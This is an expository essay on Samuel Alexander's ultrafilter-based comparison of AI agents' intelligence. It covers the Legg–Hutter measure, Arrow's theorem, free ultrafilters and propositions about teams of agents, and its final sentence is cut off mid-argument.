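# Samuel Allen Alexander's "Intelligence via Ultrafilters": comparing agents by the votes of environments

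## Agents, environments and the Legg–Hutter measure

Samuel Allen Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (*Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, 2019) is about how to decide which of two artificial agents is more intelligent. It belongs to a line of work that treats intelligence as success across many tasks, measured by the rewards an agent collects. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter had already turned this idea into a formula that gives every agent a number.

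Alexander took on the smaller problem of comparing two agents, which doesn't require giving each one a number. He hoped that a definition without numbers would be simple enough to prove theorems about. In his proposal, the environments vote, and an ultrafilter (a device from mathematical logic) determines which sets of voters win. The definitions of agents and environments come first because the later theorems depend on their details.

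### The loop of reward, observation and action

The model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment starts by sending a reward, which is a number, and an observation, which is any other information. The agent responds with an action, the environment sends a new reward and observation, and the exchange continues forever. Legg and Hutter used rewards to convey a goal, as people do when they train dogs with treats, because a test can't assume that the agent understands instructions.

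In Alexander's version both parties are functions, with no element of chance:

- An environment $e$ takes a finite sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ (possibly empty) and returns a pair $(r, o)$, where the reward $r$ is a real number and the observation $o$ is a natural number.
- An agent $A$ takes the rewards and observations so far, $r_1, o_1, \dots, r_n, o_n$, and returns an action, which is also a natural number.

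We can code observations as natural numbers without losing generality, since any computer file is already a binary number. When $A$ plays in $e$, the environment first outputs $(r_1, o_1) = e(\langle\rangle)$, before any action. The agent then takes action $a_1 = A(r_1, o_1)$, the environment responds with $(r_2, o_2) = e(a_1)$, the agent takes action $a_2 = A(r_1, o_1, r_2, o_2)$, and so on. The two functions therefore determine the whole infinite sequence. The agent's total reward is $r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots$, and $A$ outperforms $B$ on $e$ if $A$'s total is larger than $B$'s.

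Legg and Hutter describe a small environment of this kind. The agent has two actions, up and down, and receives no useful observations. In cycle $k$ its reward is $2^{-k}$ if its last action differed from the one before, and 0 otherwise. The first possible reward comes in cycle 3, when there are two past actions to compare. An agent that always plays up therefore gets a total reward of 0, while one that alternates gets $\frac18 + \frac1{16} + \cdots = \frac14$, the maximum possible.

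### Why the total has to converge

We can compare agents by total reward only if the totals exist. One function, which Alexander calls a "sensory-deprivational paradise", returns reward 1 whatever the agent does. Every agent's total there diverges to infinity, so the totals don't distinguish between agents. Alexander also allows negative rewards, which can keep the running total from settling. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) gives the example of rewards that alternate between $+1$ and $-1$.

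Alexander therefore calls any function of the right type a "pre-environment" and reserves "environment" for those in which the total reward converges for every agent. A single agent whose total diverges is enough to disqualify a function. For example, a button that gives a reward of 1 at each press is not an environment, because some agent presses it forever. The function that always gives 0 is an environment, even though every agent ties with a total of 0.

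Alexander's less trivial example is a single-player video game. The observation is the image on the screen, the actions are button presses, and the reward is the change in the displayed score since the previous image. The rewards up to any moment add up to the current score, so the total converges exactly when the score approaches a finite limit. This happens if nobody can play the game for ever, or if the score never falls and has an upper bound.

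Alexander mentions another way to get finite totals, which is to limit the $n$th reward to between $-2^{-n}$ and $2^{-n}$, but he preferred to start with the more general condition and add restrictions only where a theorem needs them. He also regards convergence as a convenience, because the results would hold without it, though the mathematics would be more tedious.

The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is to discount later rewards by a fixed factor per step. Legg and Hutter rejected this because it limits how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. With a factor of 0.95 the limit is about 20 cycles, and whatever the horizon, some task needs a longer one. They instead required that an environment's rewards never sum to more than 1, so the environment itself determines any preference for early or late reward. They grant that this looks odd if the environment is the physical universe,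 which has no built-in reward for a particular agent. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that reads the state of the world and issues rewards, but they include that system in the environment for simplicity.

### What reward has to do with intelligence

Legg and Hutter connect this framework to intelligence by surveying experts' definitions and condensing them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Alexander accepts their argument and adds that someone can design separate environments that are meant to reward creativity, pattern recognition, translating documents or analysing how proteins fold. An agent that does well in many of these either has those abilities or behaves, for practical purposes, as if it had them. He stresses "meant to" because assuming that an environment succeeds in rewarding creativity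 would beg the question.

This argument seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on which environments count. The definition also admits environments that reward only one arbitrary string of button presses, where a high total is a sign of luck. Whether reward tracks intelligence "in aggregate" depends on how one combines the rewards from different environments.

Alexander also intends his definition only for a general-purpose, reward-maximising AI that someone wants to use for many "well-defined, rational, emotionless tasks". Emotions, beliefs and understanding count only so far as they help an agent collect reward. He says the definition isn't appropriate for human beings, and that applying it to them could be dangerous. It doesn't suit them partly because it treats an agent as a fixed function that starts afresh in each environment. Such an agent can learn within an environment, because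 its actions may depend on everything it has received there, but it carries nothing over to the next one, whereas a chess player gets better or worse from game to game. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, wanted a measure for arbitrary systems. They discussed how a human would score, but concluded that it's hard to know without experiments.

The framework assumes that play never ends and that there are infinitely many environments, though a finite universe could contain only finitely many of them. Alexander defends this by pointing out that computer scientists already reason about Turing machines, idealised computers with endless memory, and that the alternative is a theory full of arbitrary cut-offs. He also considers whether skill in environments that will never occur should count towards intelligence. His example is a world-champion chess player aboard the sinking Titanic, who will almost certainly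 never play again. Alexander decides that the player's skill still counts, while admitting that the answer could go either way.

Alexander (2020) later argued, in *The Archimedean trap*, that some tasks a generally intelligent machine should manage have rewards whose structure real numbers can't accurately measure. If so, those tasks fall outside the model described here.

### Why one environment is not enough

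Alexander proves that an agent's total reward in a single deterministic environment cannot serve as a measure of its intelligence, however cleverly the environment is designed. For any such environment $e$ and any agent $A$, there is an agent $B$ that ignores all its input and still earns exactly what $A$ earns in $e$.

To prove this, let $a_1, a_2, a_3, \dots$ be the actions $A$ takes in $e$. Define $B$ as the agent that outputs $a_n$ on turn $n$, whatever rewards and observations it has received. In $e$, $B$ then takes the same actions as $A$. Since the environment's replies depend only on the actions so far, $B$ also receives the same rewards and ends with the same total.

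So if total reward in $e$ were the measure, every agent would tie with one that ignores its environment. Making $e$ richer doesn't help. Even if it runs through ten thousand different exams in succession, it is still a single function of the agent's actions, and $B$ still has the answers in advance. Alexander compares this with a remark by Sanghi and Dowe, who described a computer program in 2003 that could pass IQ tests. They remarked that administering such a test takes little more than a list of questions with known answers.

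An agent that replays another's actions can match it in one environment and fall behind in a second, as the up-and-down environment shows. Suppose $A$ plays up, up, down, and from then on repeats or switches, whichever paid. When switching pays, $A$ keeps switching and earns $\frac1{16} + \frac1{32} + \cdots = \frac18$. $B$, which replays the same actions, also earns $\frac18$. If the rule changes so that repeating pays and switching doesn't, $A$ adapts and earns $\frac18 + \frac1{16} = \frac3{16}$. $B$ still plays its old list, so it earns only the $\frac18$ for the repetition at the start.

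The philosopher Ned Block objected to the Turing test on the grounds that a big enough table of stored answers could pass it. Legg and Hutter accept the same consequence for their measure. If an agent performs well across a huge range of environments, they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table.

### The Legg–Hutter sum

Results from many environments need some rule to combine them. Legg and Hutter's rule is a weighted sum:

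$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, with each reward a fraction between 0 and 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that $\pi$ can expect to earn in $\mu$. It is an expected value because Legg and Hutter, unlike Alexander, allow agents to choose actions at random and environments to respond at random. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. With fair coins, the guess "one" is right half the time. Alexander's definition excludes this game because his environments must return one definite reward for each sequence of actions.

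$K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of it on a chosen reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string has high complexity because usually no program much shorter than the string will print it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has weight $\frac1{1024}$, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about a millionth.

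Equal weight cannot be spread over infinitely many environments, so some must count more than others. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but the correct answer on an intelligence test is 10. Weighting by simplicity means that agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average. The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An elaborate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is very easy, but it gets little weight because it is complex.

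The formula ranks some simple cases sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. The replaying agent also does badly in at least one version of the measure. Alexander and Hutter extended the sum to negative rewards and showed that, with a suitably symmetric reference machine, any agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0. This is because each environment has a counterpart of equal weight with the sign of every reward flipped, so whatever the agent gains by luck in one it loses in the other.

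Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$ exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Critics have also objected to the choice of reference machine and weights. Researchers still use the measure as a conceptual yardstick. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it to give some formal grounding to the terms "human-level AI" and "superintelligence", though they say explicitly that they are not applying it literally.

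If environments can be random, a single environment can replace the whole weighted sum. Suppose that a coin toss at the start decides whether the up-and-down environment rewards switching or repeating. From cycle 3 on, each move of an agent that ignores its input is rewarded under exactly one of the two rules, so every such agent has an expected total of half of $\frac14$, which is $\frac18$. The adaptive agent $A$ does better, with an expected total of $\frac5{32}$, the average of $\frac18$ and $\frac3{16}$. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, any weighted measure of the Legg–Hutter type equals, up to a constant factor, the expected total in one suitably mixed random environment.

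The argument against a single test relies on determinism, because in a random environment $A$'s actions can differ from one run to the next, leaving no single list to copy. Everything in the 2019 paper is deterministic, so the argument holds there. Alexander needed a rule for combining results from infinitely many environments, and he took it from the theory of elections.

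## Environments as voters: the ultrafilter comparison

To compare two agents $A$ and $B$, Alexander imagines an election in which the environments are the voters and the candidates are "$A$ is more intelligent", "$B$ is more intelligent" and "equally intelligent". An environment where $A$ earns more total reward ranks "$A$ is more intelligent" first, "equally intelligent" second and "$B$ is more intelligent" last. Where $B$ earns more, the ranking is reversed. Where they tie, "equally intelligent" comes first, followed by $A$ and then $B$, an order that Alexander chose arbitrarily. He admits that it would be more natural for each environment to name a single winner, but the theorem he borrows is about voters who rank candidates.

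### Arrow's theorem with finitely and infinitely many voters

Majority voting can fail to produce a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example that the Marquis de Condorcet found in 1785. One voter ranks three options $x, y, z$, a second ranks them $y, z, x$, and a third $z, x, y$. Two of the three prefer $x$ to $y$, two prefer $y$ to $z$, and two prefer $z$ to $x$. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they don't rank the options.

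The economist Kenneth Arrow asked which voting rules avoid such trouble. His rules turn the voters' rankings, whatever they are, into one group ranking, and he wanted them to meet two conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if every voter prefers $x$ to $y$, the group ranking puts $x$ above $y$.
- **Independence:** the group ranking of $x$ against $y$ depends only on how each voter ranks $x$ against $y$, and not on where the voters put other candidates.

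Arrow proved that with finitely many voters and at least three candidates, every rule that meets both conditions is a dictatorship, meaning that one voter's preferences always prevail. If the voters are environments, the dictator would be a single environment. Performance in a single environment cannot measure intelligence, because an agent that ignores all its input can match any other agent there.

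With infinitely many voters, some rules that are not dictatorships also meet both conditions. Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, characterised all the rules that meet them. Each rule has an ultrafilter that determines which sets of voters decide the outcome when their members agree, and every ultrafilter arises from at least one such rule. A rule is a dictatorship exactly when its ultrafilter is not free.

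The theorem doesn't fit environments perfectly. Arrow required a rule to handle every combination of rankings, but an environment's votes on $A$ against $B$, $B$ against $C$ and $A$ against $C$ all come from the same three totals, so its vote in one election constrains its votes in others. Alexander acknowledges in a footnote that this might allow other rules, but conjectures that the loophole would be hard to exploit. He adds that his definition might be the only possible one if Kirman and Sondermann's conditions are the right ones, and is better than nothing even if they aren't.

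Within a single election, the loophole is easy to exploit. Environments use only three of the six possible rankings, and none of them puts "equally intelligent" last, so majority voting works when the number of voters is odd. If more than half put $A$ first, or more than half put $B$ first, that verdict wins. Otherwise, "equally intelligent" beats both of the others. The difficulty starts with three or more agents, because the separate verdicts must then be transitive, meaning that if $A$ ranks above $B$ and $B$ above $C$, then $A$ ranks above $C$. This requirement is therefore the better argument for ultrafilters.

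### The four axioms

Number the voters 0, 1, 2 and so on. An ultrafilter $\mathcal{U}$ is a collection of sets of these numbers, which we can think of as the winning sets. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, explain its four axioms in terms of voting:

- **Properness:** the empty set is not in $\mathcal{U}$. Nobody wins without votes.
- **Upward closure:** if $X$ is in $\mathcal{U}$ and $Y$ contains $X$, then $Y$ is in $\mathcal{U}$. Extra supporters can't turn a winner into a loser.
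- **Maximality:** for every set $X$, either $X$ or its complement is in $\mathcal{U}$. However the votes fall, one side wins.
- **Closure under intersection:** if $X$ and $Y$ are in $\mathcal{U}$, so is $X \cap Y$.

The last axiom is strange for an election, because two large majorities may have few voters in common. Alexander and Pedersen derive it from transitivity. Suppose $A$ beats $B$ with the votes of $X$, and $B$ beats $C$ with the votes of $Y$. Transitivity requires $A$ to beat $C$, but only the voters in both $X$ and $Y$ are certain to prefer $A$ to $C$, and all the others might prefer $C$. So $X \cap Y$ must be a winning set by itself to guarantee that $A$ beats $C$.

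Alexander points out that one can also read "$X$ is in $\mathcal{U}$" as "$X$ contains almost every number". On that reading, closure under intersection seems obvious, but maximality seems wrong, since neither the even numbers nor the odd numbers contain almost every number. Surprisingly, both axioms can hold together without a dictator.

If the winning sets are exactly those that contain a particular voter $d$, then $d$ is a dictator and all four axioms hold. Every ultrafilter that isn't free has this form, and with finitely many voters, every ultrafilter does. Suppose instead that no voter wins alone. By maximality, each set of the form "everyone except voter $n$" wins. The intersection of these finitely many sets must also win, but it is empty, and the empty set can't win. So some voter must win alone. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) derives Arrow's theorem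 from this fact about finite sets.

The argument fails with infinitely many voters because the axiom covers only intersections of finitely many sets. It still shows that in a free ultrafilter, no finite set of voters wins and every set that leaves out only finitely many voters does.

### The comparator

Alexander defines an electorate $E$ as an infinite sequence of environments $e_0, e_1, e_2, \dots$ together with an ultrafilter $\mathcal{U}$ on their index numbers. For any two agents $A$ and $B$:

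- $A >_E B$ if $\{n : A \text{ outperforms } B \text{ on } e_n\}$ is in $\mathcal{U}$;
- $A <_E B$ if $\{n : B \text{ outperforms } A \text{ on } e_n\}$ is in $\mathcal{U}$;
- $A =_E B$ if $\{n : A \text{ and } B \text{ earn the same total on } e_n\}$ is in $\mathcal{U}$.

The election was only a way to find this definition, which doesn't mention voting. The definition depends on which agent did better in each environment, but not on how much better.

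Exactly one of the three verdicts always holds. Call the three sets in the definition $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$. They don't overlap, and together they contain every index number. Two of them can't both win, because their intersection is empty. They can't all lose either, because their complements would then win by maximality. No number lies in all three complements, so the empty set would also win, which is impossible.

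The proof of transitivity reverses the argument for the intersection axiom. If $A >_E B$ and $B >_E C$, then the environments where $A$ outperforms $B$ form a winning set, as do those where $B$ outperforms $C$, so the intersection of the two sets is also a winning set. In every environment in the intersection, $A$ earns more than $B$ and $B$ earns more than $C$, so $A$ earns more than $C$. By upward closure, the set of all environments where $A$ outperforms $C$ is a winning set, so $A >_E C$. The same steps work for $<_E$ and $=_E$.

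A measure that gives each agent a number is automatically transitive, but direct comparisons may not be, and Alexander notes that many practical ways of comparing agents are not. His comparator also ranks all possible agents at once, which avoids a common problem where adding an agent to a limited pool changes the order of those already in it.

### Three agents in a circle

Condorcet's example carries over to agents. Let agent $A$ always play action 1, $B$ always play action 2 and $C$ always play action 3. Each environment $e_n$ rewards only the first action. The reward for actions 1, 2 and 3 depends on the remainder when $n$ is divided by 3, and any other first action gets 0.

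| Remainder of $n$ | $A$ earns | $B$ earns | $C$ earns | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | $A, B, C$ |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | $B, C, A$ |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | $C, A, B$ |

$A$ outperforms $B$ for remainders 0 and 2, which is two thirds of the environments. $B$ outperforms $C$ and $C$ outperforms $A$, each in two thirds of them, so majority rule gives a cycle.

An ultrafilter can't produce such a cycle. The three remainder classes don't overlap and together include every voter, so exactly one class wins, by the argument used for the three verdicts. Suppose it is remainder 0. Every set that contains this class also wins, so $A >_E B$ and $B >_E C$. $C$ outperforms $A$ in the environments with remainder 1 or 2, but these lose even though they are two thirds of the total. The result is $A >_E B >_E C$, which is how the environments with remainder 0 rank the agents. If remainder 1 wins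 instead, the order is $B, C, A$, and for remainder 2 it is $C, A, B$.

This removes the cycle, but one third of the voters then decides every comparison, and the other two thirds have no effect. The deciding fraction can be much smaller, because for any whole number $k$, the remainders on division by $k$ split the voters into $k$ classes, and exactly one class wins. When $k$ is a million, every millionth environment decides all comparisons between agents.

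Kirman and Sondermann called this kind of power an "invisible dictator". Mihara (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, explains that arbitrarily "small", though infinite, coalitions can dictate the outcome. For example, numbered voters can be sorted by their remainder on division by 2, then 4, then 8, and so on. One class wins each time. Because two winning sets always overlap, each winning class lies inside the previous one, and it makes up half as large a share of the voters. At most one voter belongs to all the winning classes, and if the ultrafilter is free, that voter has no power alone. *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters* (2016) studies these dictators in an enlarged space of voters, where each free ultrafilter corresponds to an extra limit point.

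Mihara doesn't think a good rule must always reflect almost all individuals, especially when the "individuals" aren't ordinary human beings. In one of his interpretations, each voter is a person in one possible state of the world, and a rule that depends on few voters just ignores unlikely states. This defence partly applies to environments, since ignoring an environment's vote doesn't wrong it. But the reason for using many environments was that intelligence should show across a wide range of tasks, and the axioms don't guarantee that the decisive millionth of them is representative of the rest.

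Voters don't count equally either. Mihara (1997) proved that even in an infinite society, treating voters equally is inconsistent with unanimity and independence if the set of possible votes is modestly rich. In Alexander's setting, this means that the order in which the environments are listed matters. If $A$ outperforms $B$ in the even-numbered environments, $B$ outperforms $A$ in the odd-numbered ones, and the even numbers are a winning set, then $A$ ranks higher. If we swap the environments at positions 0 and 1, those at 2 and 3, and so on, and keep the same ultrafilter, then $B$ ranks higher, even though every environment votes as before.

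### Choosing an electorate

Two electorates with the same environments can therefore rank the same agents in opposite ways. Every infinite set of voters belongs to some free ultrafilter, so any of the three remainder classes in the three-agent example can win. $A$ ranks above $C$ if remainder 0 wins and below $C$ if remainder 1 wins.

For a fixed sequence of environments, $A$ ranks above $B$ under every free ultrafilter if $A$ outperforms $B$ in all but finitely many environments, and under none if $A$ outperforms $B$ in only finitely many. In all other cases, whether $A$ ranks above $B$ depends on the choice of free ultrafilter.

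Alexander counts this disagreement in favour of his approach. People don't ordinarily think all instances of intelligence are comparable, and different electorates might measure different types of it. He also treats the ultrafilter as a single parameter that replaces many arbitrary choices. Someone who cares more about early rewards, for instance, could choose an ultrafilter that favours environments whose rewards decrease exponentially.

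This reply is convincing when the electorates differ in subject, as in Alexander's chess example. He takes an infinite list of chess programs $P_0, P_1, P_2, \dots$. The agent plays White against $P_i$ in environment $e_{2i}$ and Black against it in $e_{2i+1}$. It receives $+1$ on the move that wins, $-1$ on the move that loses and 0 on every other move. After the game the players make dummy moves forever, since the model requires endless play. Each ultrafilter then compares agents by their skill at chess.

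Even here the ultrafilter has strange effects. The games with White have even numbers and the games with Black have odd numbers, so exactly one of these two sets is in the ultrafilter, and the games in the other set don't affect the ranking. If the White games are in the ultrafilter, an agent that wins every game as White and loses every game as Black ranks above one that draws every game as White and wins every game as Black. If the ultrafilter is free, results against any finite group of opponents don't matter either, so an agent's results against all the chess programs ever written have no effect. Alexander says that Elo ratings, the usual rating system for chess players, are "infinitely more practical", but he prefers his comparator because he can prove theorems about it.

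A free ultrafilter also does not guarantee that more than one environment affects the ranking. Alexander's definition allows any infinite sequence of environments, including one that repeats a single environment forever. No single index number is then a dictator, but the comparator still ranks agents by their totals in that one environment, which is what a free ultrafilter was meant to prevent. The same happens if the sequence contains only finitely many different environments. When the index numbers are grouped by environment, exactly one group belongs to the ultrafilter, and that group's environment alone determines the ranking.

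Banning repeats wouldn't ensure variety, because multiplying all the rewards in one environment by 1, 2, 3 and so on produces infinitely many different environments that rank every pair of agents identically. In their later paper, Alexander and Pedersen place the ultrafilter on the set of environments itself, without a numbered list. A free ultrafilter then rules out a single dictating environment, but it could still contain the set of rescaled copies. Comparing agents across a wide range of tasks therefore requires a separate condition that the winning sets be varied.

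### An ultrafilter that nobody can exhibit

Free ultrafilters exist, but every proof of their existence is non-constructive, meaning that it doesn't produce an example. Mihara notes that their existence doesn't follow from the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, which asserts that one can make infinitely many choices at once even with no rule for making them. A cleverer voting rule wouldn't avoid the problem because, as *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* shows, any non-dictatorial rule of Arrow's kind for an infinite set of voters yields a free ultrafilter, even without the axiom of choice.

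As a result, Alexander and Pedersen accept that nobody can use the method to make non-trivial comparisons between particular agents. Stipulating that a certain infinite set wins, such as the environments with remainder 0, settles the three-agent example but leaves infinitely many other sets undecided. They regard this limitation as harmless for their purpose, which is to prove general statements that hold whichever ultrafilter one picks.

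Mihara constructed a concrete rule by considering only computable sets of voters, those for which an algorithm can decide whether any given voter belongs. He goes through a list of all these sets and accepts a set as winning if infinitely many voters belong both to it and to every set accepted so far. Among computable sets, the accepted ones behave like a free ultrafilter. Even so, no ordinary computer could apply the rule, because each step requires an "oracle", an imaginary device that can determine whether the set a program lists is finite or infinite. Mihara had proved earlier that a rule that works without such help must be dictatorial.

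His construction would give an answer in the three-agent example, because the remainder classes are computable. Which class wins would depend on the order of the list. But the construction wouldn't handle all of Alexander's comparisons. Deciding whether $A$ outperforms $B$ in a given environment requires comparing two infinite sums, and no algorithm can do that in general. The set of environments where $A$ does better therefore needn't be computable.

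Alexander sees an advantage in non-constructiveness. Some scholars hold that intelligence is impossible to define, and he argues that his paper vindicates them "in a real and formal sense", because apart from degenerate cases his comparators depend on an object that nobody can exhibit. He can still prove theorems about the comparators. The vindication seems slight, because the definition is explicit and nobody can exhibit just one of its ingredients. The Legg–Hutter measure has no such ingredient. Nobody can compute it exactly, but for a given reference machine the formula defines a definite number for each agent.

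## Theorems about combined agents and agents that stop early

Nobody can use a free ultrafilter to compare two particular agents in practice, so the value of the definition depends on the general theorems it supports. Alexander was looking for what he calls structural properties, which are theorems that let us infer how a modified or combined agent ranks from how the original agents rank. In his introductory example, if each member of one team is more intelligent than its counterpart in another, we might expect the first team as a whole to be more intelligent too.

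Alexander hoped that algebraic rules of this kind would reveal qualitative facts about intelligence, beyond the scores of individual agents. He describes his theorems as "humble and few", but believes they are the first of their kind for measures in the style of Legg and Hutter. He doubts that anyone could prove similar theorems about Elo ratings, because a chess player's rating depends partly on the order of the results. His agents are fixed and deterministic, which makes proofs easier.

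### Teams that choose by the first observation

An agent receives its first observation before it acts, so it can use that observation to decide how to behave. For any agents $A$ and $B$, Alexander defines a team $A \oplus B$ that acts as $A$ throughout an environment if the first observation is even, and as $B$ throughout if it is odd. Only one member acts in each environment, so the two never cooperate within one.

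**Proposition 13.** If an electorate ranks $A$ above $A'$ and $B$ above $B'$, it also ranks the team $A \oplus B$ above the team $A' \oplus B'$.

The proof splits the index numbers into those whose environments begin with an even observation and those whose environments begin with an odd one. Exactly one of these is a winning set. Suppose it is the even set. The environments where $A$ outperforms $A'$ also form a winning set, so the intersection of the two is a winning set. In every environment in the intersection, $A \oplus B$ acts exactly like $A$ and $A' \oplus B'$ acts exactly like $A'$, so $A \oplus B$ earns more. The set of environments where $A \oplus B$ outperforms $A' \oplus B'$ therefore contains a winning set, which makes it a winning set too. If the odd set is the winning set, the same argument works with $B$ and $B'$.

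Each case of the proof uses only one of the two assumptions. If the even set wins, $B$ and $B'$ can be any agents, because the team's rank depends only on what it does after an even opening. The theorem needs both assumptions only because it must hold whichever set wins. This makes the theorem less impressive than the slogan "better members make a better team" suggests.

### Teams that choose when their members disagree

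Alexander also defines a more general team, $A \oplus_X B$, where $X$ is any set of finite reward-observation sequences. The team plays the action that both members would play until they first disagree. If the sequence received by then belongs to $X$, the team acts as $A$ from then on, and otherwise it acts as $B$. When $X$ contains exactly the sequences that open with an even observation, this is the same team as $A \oplus B$.

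**Proposition 15.** For every electorate $E$, all agents $A$ and $B$, and every set $X$, either $A \oplus_X B =_E A$ or $A \oplus_X B =_E B$.

To prove this, let $S$ be the set of index numbers of environments in which the team acts exactly like $A$ throughout. In all the other environments it acts exactly like $B$, because it must have followed $B$ at the first disagreement, and before that all three agents played the same actions. Either $S$ or its complement wins. If $S$ wins, the team earns the same total as $A$ in a winning set of environments, so it ties with $A$. If the complement wins, the team likewise ties with $B$.

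Alexander compares the team to a politician who looks like Lincoln to Lincoln's voters and so wins the election, no matter how he looks to Douglas's supporters.

The result is odd when the members have complementary skills. Suppose environments with an even opening contain translation tasks and those with an odd opening contain chess problems. $A$ earns 1 on every translation task and 0 on every chess problem, while $B$ does the reverse. The team $A \oplus B$ then earns 1 everywhere. If the set of even-opening environments wins, the comparator ranks the team equal to $A$, so the team's chess ability does not affect its ranking. If the odd set wins, its translation ability does not. A weighted sum that gives each half a weight of $\frac12$ would score the specialists 0.5 each and the team 1, which fits much better with the idea that intelligence is success in a wide range of environments.

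Any finite team of specialists still ties with one of its members, because we can build the team by adding one agent at a time and applying Proposition 15 at each step. An infinite team can rank above all of its members. Suppose environment $e_n$ gives its number $n$ as the first observation, and agent $C_n$ earns 1 in $e_n$ and 0 elsewhere. An agent that acts as $C_n$ when its first observation is $n$ earns 1 in every environment. It therefore outperforms each $C_n$ in all environments but one, and ranks above every $C_n$ under any free ultrafilter.

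Alexander argues that Proposition 15 is less incompatible than it seems with measures that weight environments by Kolmogorov complexity. Someone could contrive a reference machine on which environments with odd openings are very complex, so that their weights are tiny and $A \oplus B$ scores almost the same as $A$. A weighted sum can therefore imitate the strange result if someone chooses the machine badly, whereas an ultrafilter makes it unavoidable.

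### What the general team needs

For the general team, Alexander proves a version of the "better members" theorem with stronger assumptions.

**Proposition 16.** If $A$ and $B$ both rank above $A'$ and both rank above $B'$, then $A \oplus_X B >_E A' \oplus_X B'$.

This follows from Proposition 15, which implies that the team $A \oplus_X B$ ties with $A$ or $B$ and the team $A' \oplus_X B'$ ties with $A'$ or $B'$. The assumptions cover all four combinations.

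Alexander observes only that more general teams "seem" to need more demanding assumptions. A small example shows that the assumptions of Proposition 13 really are too weak here. Let every environment in the electorate reward the agent's first two actions as follows, and nothing else:

- Playing 1 first earns 2, and playing 2 first earns 4.
- Playing 3 first earns nothing, but playing 1 next then earns 1, and playing 2 next earns 3.

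$A$ always plays 1 and earns 2, while $B$ always plays 2 and earns 4. $A'$ plays 3 and then 1 forever, which earns 1, and $B'$ plays 3 and then 2 forever, which earns 3. So $A$ beats $A'$ and $B$ beats $B'$. Let $X$ contain the sequences with exactly one reward and one observation. A team then follows its first-named member if the members disagree on their opening move, and its second if they first disagree later. $A$ and $B$ disagree on the opening move, so their team follows $A$ and earns 2. $A'$ and $B'$ first disagree on the second move, so their team follows $B'$ and earns 3. The team of $A$ and $B$ therefore loses to the team of $A'$ and $B'$ in every environment, and so under every ultrafilter, even though each of its members beats its counterpart.

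Alexander found no structural properties for other kinds of teamwork. He suggests this may be because real-world intelligence is not monolithic, while his comparators are a "rather monolithic" approximation of it. The example of the translator and the chess player supports this, since the comparator can count only one of their team's two skills.

### Why weighted sums behave differently

Alexander points out that Proposition 13 depends on ignoring how much one agent outperforms another by. If the size of the difference counts, an agent can do slightly worse than its rival in one half of the environments and make up for it in the other half. Suppose that the environments with even openings have a total weight of $\frac12$, as do those with odd openings, and that the agents earn these totals:

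| Agent | After an even opening | After an odd opening | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| $B$ | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| $A'$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| $B'$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $A \oplus B$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $A' \oplus B'$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

$A$ and $B$ score far higher than $A'$ and $B'$, but their team scores lower because it uses each agent only where that agent is weak.

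This doesn't seem to be a fault in the weighted sum. $A' \oplus B'$ earns more than $A \oplus B$ in every environment, so any rule that respects unanimity must rank it higher, and the ultrafilter comparator does too. Proposition 13 still holds for the comparator because it doesn't rank both $A$ and $B$ above their counterparts. If the even set wins, $A$ ranks below $A'$, because $A$ earns 0.4 and $A'$ earns 0.5 in the even environments, and the odd environments, where $A$ earns 1 and $A'$ earns 0, don't count. If the odd set wins, $B$ ranks below $B'$ for the same reason.

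### The team questions for the Legg–Hutter measure

The 2019 paper ends with open questions about whether its theorems carry over to other measures. Three of them concern teams and the Legg–Hutter measure $\Upsilon$:

- **Question 23:** if $\Upsilon(A) > \Upsilon(A')$ and $\Upsilon(B) > \Upsilon(B')$, must $A \oplus B$ score higher than $A' \oplus B'$?
- **Question 24:** must it do so if $A$ and $B$ each score higher than both $A'$ and $B'$?
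- **Question 25:** under the assumption of Question 24, must $A \oplus_X B$ score higher than $A' \oplus_X B'$ for every set $X$?

These questions seem to have no published answer. Alexander and Hutter cite the 2019 comparators but don't take them up. Alexander and colleagues study a different kind of team, which picks a member at random at the start and whose score is the weighted average of its members' scores. But the definitions are enough to show that the answer to all three questions is no.

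The reason is that an agent can plan separately for even and odd openings. In Legg and Hutter's model, as in Alexander's, the environment sends the first observation before the agent acts. An agent's score is therefore the sum of two parts,

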